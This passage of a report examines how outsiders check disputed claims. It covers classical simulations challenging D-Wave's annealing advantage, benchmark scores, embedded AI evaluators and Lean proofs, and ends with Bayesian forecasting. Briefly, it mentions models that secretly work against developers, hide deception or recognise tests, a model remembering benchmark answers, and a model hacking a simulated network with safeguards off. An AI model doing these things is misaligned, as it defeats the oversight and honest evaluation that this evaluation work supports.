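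The team had no exact answer for a diamond lattice with 192 spins, so it compared two runs with different table sizes and loop corrections. The runs agreed closely on all 18,336 pair correlations, with a difference of about 2% on the error measure above. This is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, since both runs could share an error, but D-Wave relied on the same kind of indirect evidence for its own large lattices. The team also recovered the expected scaling on cylinders and diamond lattices with hundreds of spins.

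### A second method from Lausanne

Mauron and Carleo (2025) followed days later with *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*. Working at EPFL, the Swiss federal university in Lausanne, they used time-dependent variational Monte Carlo. The method starts with a formula for the quantum state that contains adjustable numbers. At each step of the anneal, the program changes those numbers so that the state follows the laws of quantum mechanics as closely as the formula allows, and estimates the averages it needs by random sampling.

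Their formula had a term for every pair of spins and every group of four. With 128 spins there are about 10.7 million groups of four, too many to give each its own number, so they calculated each group's term from numbers assigned to pairs. King and colleagues had tried a simple formula of the same family on square lattices and found it stable but not accurate enough. On the diamond lattice, adding groups of three had not helped, but adding groups of four made the formula accurate enough.

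Mauron and Carleo simulated 7 ns anneals of diamond lattices with up to 128 spins in a few days on at most four graphics processors, and reported errors below 7%. They estimated that, for 576 spins on all of the Frontier supercomputer, their method would need a few hours and matrix product states would need 10³⁵ years. The second figure is 10¹⁷ times what the preprint's numbers give for the same lattice and a longer anneal, so such estimates are weak evidence.

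The 7% is also partly an extrapolation. Mauron and Carleo had reference values only up to 50 spins, and most of these came from the annealer itself. For larger lattices, they assumed that the error rises linearly with a quantity their program could calculate internally. They acknowledged that the annealer was still faster overall for a user willing to accept its lower accuracy.

### D-Wave tests the classical method

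King and ten colleagues, most of them from outside D-Wave, replied in April 2025 with a comment on the Flatiron paper. They praised both challenges but noted that neither covered the biclique lattices, the ±1 couplings or the longest anneals. They also noted that the Flatiron team had tested its three-dimensional results only up to 54 qubits and had calculated correlations for pairs but not for groups of four. They concluded that the new methods "narrow the parameter space" of the claim without overturning it.

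Most of these points were fair, and the Flatiron team answered one of them in a later version with the 192-spin test and the scaling of the diamond lattice. The point about computing time was less convincing because it relied on another extrapolated running time for a method nobody had tried to improve. The Flatiron program took 15.5 seconds to calculate one pair correlation on a 50-qubit diamond lattice. The largest lattice has about 4.3 billion groups of four qubits, so at that speed, 300 problems would take more than 600,000 years on one processor. But as the reply acknowledged, nobody would calculate the Binder cumulant one group at a time if sampling were available.

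The reply also raised the target for challengers by reporting that D-Wave had now simulated cubic lattices with up to 3,367 qubits on a newer processor and measured an exponent of 2.80 ± 0.32. This result is useful evidence about the machine, but it is a new, later claim, and not addressing it doesn't invalidate a challenge to the March paper. The reply's criticism of Mauron and Carleo's straight-line fit was sound, because a curve would have fitted their points equally well.

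In August 2025 D-Wave went further and tested the Flatiron method itself. Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, used the annealer as the reference and measured the classical method's error against it. If the two sets of errors are independent, their squares add up:

(difference between the two)² ≈ (annealer's error)² + (classical error)²

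So if the two differ by 13% and the annealer's own error is 5%, the classical error is about 12%.

On cubic lattices with 54 qubits, where matrix product states still provide a reference, the classical error rose steeply with longer anneals and was much higher with ±1 couplings. In the most extreme cases, the loop corrections increased the error. Tindall and colleagues had predicted that errors would fall on larger cubic lattices, which lack the troublesome loops of three links. But at 128 qubits, Nocera and colleagues found that the estimated error stayed level with fine couplings at 20 ns and rose with ±1 couplings.

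The 54-qubit result is strong because it does not rely on the annealer being accurate. At 128 qubits, the researchers had to assume that the annealer's error was no larger than at 54, which is close to the point in dispute. The assumption hardly matters for the ±1 couplings. If the two methods differ by 30%, an annealer error of 5% implies a classical error of about 30%, and an annealer error of 10% implies one of 28%. The assumption matters a great deal for fine couplings, where the two errors are similar.

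### The biclique lattices

*Science* published the Flatiron paper on 21 May 2026. Five days later D-Wave stated that its result stood, and in June King and colleagues posted a letter on the journal's website about the limits of the Flatiron method. By then much of the defence relied on the biclique. In the largest biclique, each pair of qubits connects to 24 others, and the computation needed for a tensor network that follows the lattice grows exponentially with the number of connections.

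Dries Sels, who had worked on the Flatiron paper, answered within a month with a different method. *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (Sels, 2026) treats each qubit as a classical arrow that rotates under the pull of its neighbours. The starting directions include random sideways components to represent quantum uncertainty, and the program averages over many random starts. Having many neighbours per qubit defeats tensor networks, but it improves this approximation because the neighbours' individual fluctuations average out.

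On bicliques of 8 to 16 spins, Sels compared the overall order in each random magnet with the exact value. The correlation was above 99% for short and medium anneals and fell by a few per cent for long ones. On bicliques of up to 64 spins and anneals of up to 40 ns, Sels used the Binder cumulant to obtain an exponent of 5.96, close to the predicted 6. The method needed so little computation that Sels could have simulated tens of thousands of spins.

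Sels left out the tightly linked pairs, calling them a by-product of fitting the problem onto D-Wave's chip, so the problems differed slightly from those the annealer had run. The result also does not show that the method gets the individual correlations right to within a few per cent. It matters mainly for the scaling test. If an approximation with classical arrows that needs little computation produces the right exponent on a biclique, an annealer does not show that it did something classically hard by producing the same exponent.

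*Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment* (Wiersema, September 2026) examined individual correlations. Wiersema was a co-author of the original *Science* paper who had since moved to the Flatiron Institute. The study extended the Lausanne approach to all four lattices at 7 and 20 ns, with fine couplings. Wiersema reported errors about as low as the annealer's for every size with a reliable reference, although the method did less well on the larger cubic lattices.

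Wiersema also simulated a 72-qubit biclique at 20 ns, a system too large to solve exactly. The simulation and the annealer differed by about 7.6%. The two errors add in quadrature, so if the annealer's error was 5%, the simulation's was a little under 6%.

Much of the improvement came from better sampling. With an ordinary sampler, the error on one biclique was 41%. When the program ran copies at several temperatures and let them swap states, the error fell to 3.3%. King and colleagues had tried a neural-network version of the same general method and could not get it to work on large problems. When a classical method fails in a vendor's paper, the cause may be how the researchers set it up.

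The simulations took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, compared with seconds on the annealer. The computation required for the most demanding step grows as the sixth power of the number of spins, so going from 128 spins to 567 would multiply it by about 7,600. Wiersema called the largest cases "prohibitively expensive" for the present program but said a better formula might change this. The ±1 couplings remained untested. Two outside physicists had found a flaw that affected the reported errors in an earlier version of the study, and Wiersema has published the code and data so that others can look for more.

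### What the challengers have matched

The table shows where the dispute stood in September 2026. "Pairs" means correlations between pairs of spins, and "scaling" means how correlations grow with lattice size and annealing time.

| Lattice and size | Annealing time | Couplings | Quantity | Matched by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, up to 64 qubits | 7 and 20 ns | fine | pairs | Tindall and colleagues, with lower error than the annealer; Wiersema |
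| Cylinder, up to 324 | several | fine | scaling, from pairs | Tindall and colleagues |
| Diamond, up to about 50 | 7 and 20 ns | fine | pairs | Tindall and colleagues, with lower error; Wiersema; Mauron and Carleo at 7 ns |
| Diamond, 128 to 192 | 7 or 20 ns | fine | pairs | the same three, by internal checks only |
| Diamond, hundreds | several | fine | scaling | Tindall and colleagues from pairs; nobody from the Binder cumulant |
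| Cubic, up to 54 | 7 and 20 ns | fine | pairs | Tindall and colleagues; Wiersema, less well at the larger sizes |
| Cubic, 432 (later 3,367) | up to 40 ns | fine and ±1 | scaling | none of these methods |
| Biclique, small | 7 and 20 ns | fine | pairs | Wiersema |
| Biclique, 72 | 20 ns | fine | pairs | Wiersema, within 7.6% of the annealer |
| Biclique, up to 96 | up to 40 ns | fine | scaling | Sels, on up to 64 spins without the linked pairs |
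| Three-dimensional and biclique | any | ±1 | pairs or scaling | none of these methods |

The gaps may be smaller than the table suggests, because Hernández's August 2026 preprint also reports classical results more accurate than an annealer's on some spin glasses. But the original task was to produce complete readings of all the spins, and most of the challenges only calculated averages from them.

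Three of the four challenges came from one institute and had overlapping authors, so the four are not fully independent. But their methods differ, so a mistake in belief propagation would not affect Wiersema's program. D-Wave shared the test problems, which let the challengers compare errors problem by problem.

### Refuted, narrowed, or matched at a higher cost

Whether these results refute the 2025 claim depends on which version of it one has in mind.

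Nobody has refuted the million-year estimate for matrix product states. The challengers agree that this method cannot handle the large lattices, and Mauron and Carleo's own estimate is far higher. In the terms Rønnow and colleagues proposed in 2014, D-Wave demonstrated a "potential speedup" over the methods it had tested.

The broad claim that classical computers cannot do these simulations is wrong for a large part of the original experiment. It was wrong almost from publication for diamond lattices with fine couplings and short anneals, since the Flatiron preprint appeared the same month. King and colleagues later said they had not published an extrapolated time for the 7 ns diamond lattices because they considered those problems vulnerable to such classical methods, but the announcements did not mention this.

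The narrower claim that some of the simulations are beyond the reach of classical computers remains open. The best candidates are large cubic lattices, ±1 couplings and the longest anneals. The August 2025 test gives the claim some support, but only against belief propagation. A further test is practical because reference answers already exist for 54-qubit cubic lattices with ±1 couplings. Wiersema or anyone else with the published code could try the newer method on those lattices.

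Classical simulations that match the annealer's results disprove the claim that the task is impossible for classical computers, but the annealer can still be faster. On the problems that Wiersema simulated, it is still many thousands of times faster. That could matter to a physicist who needs thousands of such simulations and can accept errors of a few per cent. But this lead can shrink as software improves, and 18 months of work had already reduced some of the supposedly impossible calculations to a few days on a handful of processors.

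### Standing arrangements for checking quantum claims

These checks happened because a few physicists found the problem interesting. Two schemes aim to make such checking routine.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to determine whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs to run. Companies first describe their design, then submit a detailed development plan, and finally have their hardware tested by government-appointed experts. These experts see confidential information that outside physicists would not get, which removes much of the vendor's usual advantage. But the programme assesses whether a future machine is feasible and useful, so it would not have settled the dispute over correlations in a diamond lattice.

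The open quantum advantage tracker, a public list of specific problems to which anyone can submit quantum or classical results, is closer to what this dispute needed. IBM, the companies Algorithmiq and BlueQubit, and researchers at the Flatiron Institute launched it in November 2025. The problems fall into three groups: estimating a physical quantity, finding the lowest-energy state, and tasks whose answers a classical computer can easily check. In the lowest-energy group, the lowest valid energy submitted wins, even if nobody knows the true minimum.

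Some of the organisers sell quantum hardware or software, so they have an interest in which problems appear on the list. Still, a dated public entry would have spared readers much of the confusion over D-Wave's result. It could have listed the ±1 cubic lattice as unmatched and the small diamond lattice as matched, with the error and computing time for each.

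## Checking AI developers' claims from outside

D-Wave's critics could test its 2025 claim without a D-Wave machine, because the company had shared its test problems and they could try to solve them on any computer. To check a claim about an AI model, outsiders usually need the model itself, which runs on its developer's computers. The developer decides which version they can use, how much computing power it gets, and whether they see anything besides its final answers.

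### Five kinds of check

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a public test through the public interface | the score a customer could get that day | whether the model had seen the answers; what unreleased versions can do |
| Test on held-out questions | that the skill extends to questions the developer has not seen | whether the questions resemble anyone's real work |
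| Test with special access, such as an unreleased version or one without safeguards | what the model can do outside the limits of the product | whether other outsiders would get the same result |
| Read raw transcripts | how the model reached its answers, including by cheating or with help | how typical those runs were, if the developer chose them |
| Verify the output itself | that a particular answer is right | how often the model succeeds, and how much people contributed |

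The checks further down generally give firmer evidence, but none makes the others unnecessary. Verifying the output doesn't require access to the model. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying. But one right answer supports only the weakest kind of claim, that a system solved one case.

A rerun is the cheapest check and tests the product customers pay for, but an exact rerun is harder than it sounds. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, warns that reproducing a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which most leading developers keep secret. She also warns that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

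Raw transcripts record everything in a run, including the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought". OpenAI's staff learned from such reasoning that GPT-5.2 remembered a SWE-bench task, but customers often see only a summary of the reasoning. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning.

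### FrontierMath and the two scores for o3

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. The best models of the time solved less than 2% of the set. On 20 December OpenAI previewed o3 and announced that it had solved about 25%.

Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known it was involved. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the lack of openness a mistake. He said the group could not have disclosed the partnership earlier and should have negotiated harder.

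OpenAI may well have kept that promise, since a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored far more than 25%. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by adjusting the harness until the score improves, and outsiders had no way to find out whether this had happened.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test, well below the score OpenAI had reported. Sampling error probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and noted that the question set had changed, growing from 180 questions to 290.

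If the larger set kept all the old questions, the change of questions explains at most nine or ten of the 15 points. A score of 25% on the first set is 45 correct answers. Even if the December model had failed every new question, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%.

The remaining differences are the model and its computing budget. The o3 that customers received was a different model from the one OpenAI had previewed, as its ARC-AGI scores had also shown. At the preview, OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. The pair of numbers OpenAI published was therefore defensible, but most people remembered the higher one. Nothing in the episode shows that 25% was false for the December system, but no outsider confirmed it.

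Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's role alongside the benchmark and withholds the solutions to about 50 problems from the company. This is a useful safeguard, but 50 problems are too few for a precise test. If a model scores around 40%, the difference between its results on 240 known problems and 50 held-out ones has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so a 10-point gain from leakage could easily be mistaken for chance. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the group's open Erdős problems is much easier to interpret than either of o3's scores, because there were no solutions to leak and the budget was fixed.

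### A cybersecurity claim that held up

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own risk scale. Such a rating is both a warning and an advertisement, so it deserves an outside check. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provided one on 1 December 2026 and concluded that its results supported the rating.

The institute tested the models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They followed good security practice, left no deliberate way in, and expected the network to hold for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6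 Sol failed every time.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample but a clear result. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would pass all twelve less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the test was not easy for every recent model. The institute designed the network itself, so OpenAI could not have picked a test that its models were already known to pass.

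The conditions determine what the result means:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The test therefore measured the models' ability, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions against applying the results to the public versions.
- No security team was watching. A real company might notice an intruder during the five hours or more that a run took.
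- A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.
- No person helped the models during the attack.

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the fastest time in the headline. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but the median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gets the scope right. It answers "Yes, in a test setting" and adds that the result does not show that a member of the public could break into a real company. It also doesn't rank OpenAI's models against their rivals, which the institute expects to test later.

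Nobody with an ordinary account can repeat this test, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version without safeguards. The next best confirmation would come from a second evaluator with the same access, using a different network.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside testers with special access used to arrive late in a model's development. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let them test early versions before release, and it arranged tests of GPT-5's autonomy, deception and hacking ability, among other things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is not enough, because developers use models internally long before release, much of the risk depends on the monitoring around a model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research is mainly concerned with safety, but the case for earlier access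 also applies to capability claims. An evaluator working inside the company could find out how many versions the company tried, what it trained them on and how much computing produced the best score.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

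Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large assessment under such access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

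Much of the public case for that figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could believe in some acceleration without being confident that it was twofold.

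METR had seen more than these numbers, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question either.

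The public still learned something through outside access that it would not otherwise have known. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

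### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is to follow |
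| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | training runs, by analysing the inner workings of models | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, supplies their devices and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version.

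The rule about internal models would leave a serious gap in any check of a capability claim. An assessor could test an internal model, find that the announcement about it was exaggerated, and be unable to tell the public. Some of the boldest announcements concern such models, including those of the o3 preview and the 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction on quoting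 employees keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony from the people who know most.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The Apollo pilot's team will assess four specific statements, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, in which a developer commits to a claim and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. The design would also suit capability claims well. For a launch announcement, the developer might commit to the claim that it tested three versions of a model and published the score of the one it released.

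### Owning the machine and visiting the laboratory

Outside physicists had a different kind of access to D-Wave's annealers. Researchers at the University of Southern California, Google and NASA could test problems of their own that the company hadn't seen, choose the settings and run the same chip again months later. Rønnow and colleagues found no speedup in 2014 and published the result with their reasoning.

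Evaluators of closed AI models test a system that the developer can update or withdraw. They often work in the developer's building and on its equipment, and they can lose access when their agreement with the developer ends. The nearest AI counterpart to a D-Wave machine on a university campus is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, keep and test again years later.

Embedded evaluators such as METR can examine the records of a training run, whereas D-Wave's customers couldn't learn from owning an annealer what the company had tried and abandoned. The physicists had less access to the company, but they produced data that critics such as Shin and colleagues could use without running the machine.

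An organisation that has bought an expensive machine also has a reason to want it to work, though Google's own team reported that its annealer did not outperform Selby's solver.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Outsiders can avoid most of these difficulties when checking mathematical proofs. In a language called Lean, a proof consists of steps small enough for a program to check. A small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The reader has to trust the kernel but not the proof's author, whether that is a person, a company or an AI model.

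On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in full. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer, along with a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. Nobody needed access to Claude to check the proof.

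People still have to confirm that the computer has checked the intended statement. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), where s is a complex number. Leaving aside the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, it states that

if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A specialist can compare those few lines, and the definition of ζ behind them, with a textbook. This comparison is essential because the checker would also accept a proof of a similar-looking version that covered only zeros with an imaginary part between 0 and three trillion. Mathematicians had already established that version by calculation. The specialist should also list the axioms that the proof uses, because Lean lets an author assume something as an extra axiom instead of proving it.

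For a famous conjecture, dozens of experts will make this comparison. Obscure problems get less attention, and their original wording may be ambiguous. That was the trouble with some of Google DeepMind's formal Erdős results.

The checker also doesn't show who had the ideas. In an account quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is therefore proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that Claude and a mathematician found a proof. Whether Claude could have found it alone is a separate question, which someone could examine by reading the transcripts of the work or by giving the model other problems without a mathematician to guide it.

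OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. According to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, about 45% of them (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer could check, which leaves about 400 for people to read. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error.

Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that rate can't be used to estimate how many contain errors, since nobody could have read them all in a day. For a paper with complete code, a reader mainly needs to compare the formal statement with the claim in the text. Confidence in the others should depend on whether a specialist has gone through the argument. A forecaster counting the model's successes should count the two groups separately.

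Few other AI claims can be checked so clearly. A claim to have compromised a test network comes close, because the institute could see whether the attack had succeeded. Medical advice or a research plan may take months to prove right or wrong, so the public has to rely more on whoever evaluated it.

### Judging an evaluator's independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating if it lost a developer's goodwill. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers the computing. Goodfire is a company, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a possible sale is an interest readers should know about.

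Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the developers they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title's question with a flat "No". The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. That standard may be hard to meet in a field with so few experts, but disclosing the ties doesn't remove them.

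The evaluator should be able to choose what to examine, and the developer should not be able to end the work because it dislikes the results. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank examiner's powers come from the state. Until a law guarantees access, an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

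An evaluator's contract shows what it may publish, and its past reports show what it is willing to publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator that publicly rejects a company's argument while accepting its conclusion is probably not just trying to please the company. This is the best answer to Gyges so far, though it shows how METR acted in this case and not what would happen in a worse dispute.

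Even honest evaluators make mistakes, and other people can find them only if they can see the raw data. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, because these could help other developers move faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. Two outside physicists found a flaw in Wiersema's simulation of the D-Wave experiment, but no outsider can check the redacted part of METR's evidence in that way.

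## Turning a disputed claim into a probability

After checking the baseline, the test problems, the budget and any replication, a forecaster still has to give a number. A probability such as 36% can be shown to be wrong over many forecasts, unlike a verdict such as "promising but contested". The forecaster can also work out how far the next piece of evidence should move it. All the inputs in the worked examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured, for instance, how often vendors announce false claims.

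Suppose that before the vendor announces anything, a claim has a 20% chance of being true as stated, and that the vendor announces 90% of its true claims and 40% of its false ones. The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The announcement is 90/40 = 2.25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.5625/1.5625 = 36%.

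Next, an independent team confirms the result. If a confirmation is eight times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, the odds rise to 4.5 and the probability to 82%. With the same evidence, a reader who started at 5% would reach 49%, and one who started at 50% would reach 95%. Two careful people can read the same evidence and still disagree, so they should compare their starting figures before they argue about the evidence.

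How selectively a vendor announces its claims matters as much as the starting probability. If it announces every claim, true or false, an announcement is no evidence that the claim is true. If it announces 90% of its true claims but only 10% of its false ones, an announcement raises a starting probability of 20% to 69%. A vendor that releases its test problems has more reason to hold back false claims, because outsiders would soon expose them, so its announcements deserve more weight.

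### When the confirmation shares the vendor's data

The factor of eight could come from a team that confirms 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. But suppose the team reruns the vendor's own test questions, and the model had seen the answers in training. The rerun will then succeed as often as it would for a true claim. How much the confirmation is worth depends on how many false claims go wrong in this shared way:

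| Share of false claims with a fault in the shared data | Chance that the rerun confirms a false claim | Probability after one confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 82% |
| a quarter | 27.5% | 62% |
| half | 45% | 50% |
| all | 80% | 36% |

More reruns of the same kind add very little. In the third row, a second team using the same questions raises the probability only from 50% to 53%. Two teams each using their own questions would raise it to 97%. A rerun of a public benchmark through the developer's interface usually belongs in one of the lower rows.

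### A year without a refutation

In 2017 Aaronson proposed taking D-Wave's latest speedup seriously if nobody had matched it classically after a year or so. A refutation arrived within weeks, but the proposal was sound and is easy to model. Start at 30%, and suppose that critics have a 10% chance each month of refuting the claim if it is false and no chance if it is true. A false claim then survives twelve months with a probability of 0.9¹², or 28%. After a quiet year, the probability that the claim is true is

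0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.28) = 60%

The result depends heavily on the monthly chance, and so on whether capable people are trying:

| Quiet months | 10% a month | 2% a month | Nobody trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| 6 | 45% | 33% | 30% |
| 12 | 60% | 35% | 30% |
| 24 | 84% | 41% | 30% |

A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that nobody is trying should assign a probability of about 40% after a year. Named groups, published code and preprints reporting partial progress are good signs of effort. D-Wave's 2025 simulation claim attracted all three. A claim about an AI model that only its developer can run belongs in the last column, however long the silence lasts.

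A vendor's own silence is also evidence, but against its claim. Aaronson wrote that D-Wave's partnership with Lockheed Martin had probably produced no convincing evidence of a speedup, since otherwise someone would have "trumpeted" it. With the earlier inputs, a vendor keeps quiet about 10% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones. If it had every opportunity to announce a success and did not, a 20% chance that the claim is true falls to 4%.

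### Google's 2019 claim

A false claim can take much longer to refute than D-Wave's did in 2017. On 23 October 2019 Google announced that Sycamore, a quantum computer with 53 working qubits, had needed 200 seconds for a task that would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. The machine ran random sequences of quantum operations and read out strings of 53 zeros and ones, some of which should appear more often than others. Google estimated Sycamore's score at 0.002, where 1 means that the strings have the right frequencies and 0 means that they are pure noise. *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020) called the machine a remarkable achievement but pointed out that the claim rested on "the authors' own best classical runtime estimates".

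LaRose (2024), in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, traces what happened to the 10,000 years:

| Date | Classical time for Google's task | Estimated or run? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 195 days on the same supercomputer | estimated |
| May 2020 | 12 hours, if the hardware ran at full efficiency | estimated |
| March 2021 | 5 days on 60 graphics processors, with strings that were not independent of one another | run |
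| November 2021 | 15 hours on 512 graphics processors | run |
| June 2024 | 86 seconds on 1,432 graphics processors, for three times as many strings | run |

Sycamore's low score made it easier to match, because a classical program had to reach only 0.002 and could skip most of the calculation. The team behind the November 2021 result cut eight links out of its network. Each cut halved the score, leaving 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039, which was still above the target. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) puts the total gain in classical speed at ten orders of magnitude, which would reduce 10,000 years to about half a minute.

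LaRose calls a claim refuted only when a classical computer has done the task faster than the quantum computer, which didn't happen in this case until June 2024. The 2021 result counts as a "weak refutation", because a larger classical machine using the same method could reasonably have beaten the quantum computer's time of 200 seconds.

A forecaster who had applied the 10% column to this claim would have reached 84% after 24 months, and the weak refutation came twelve days later. The forecaster's mistake would have been to treat those months as a period without progress, because by May 2020 the estimate had already fallen from 10,000 years to 12 hours. Such partial progress should lower the probability even though the claim still stands. It should also raise the monthly chance of a refutation, since each of these programs built on earlier ones. LaRose credits Google with speeding up the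 work by releasing its exact circuits and output.

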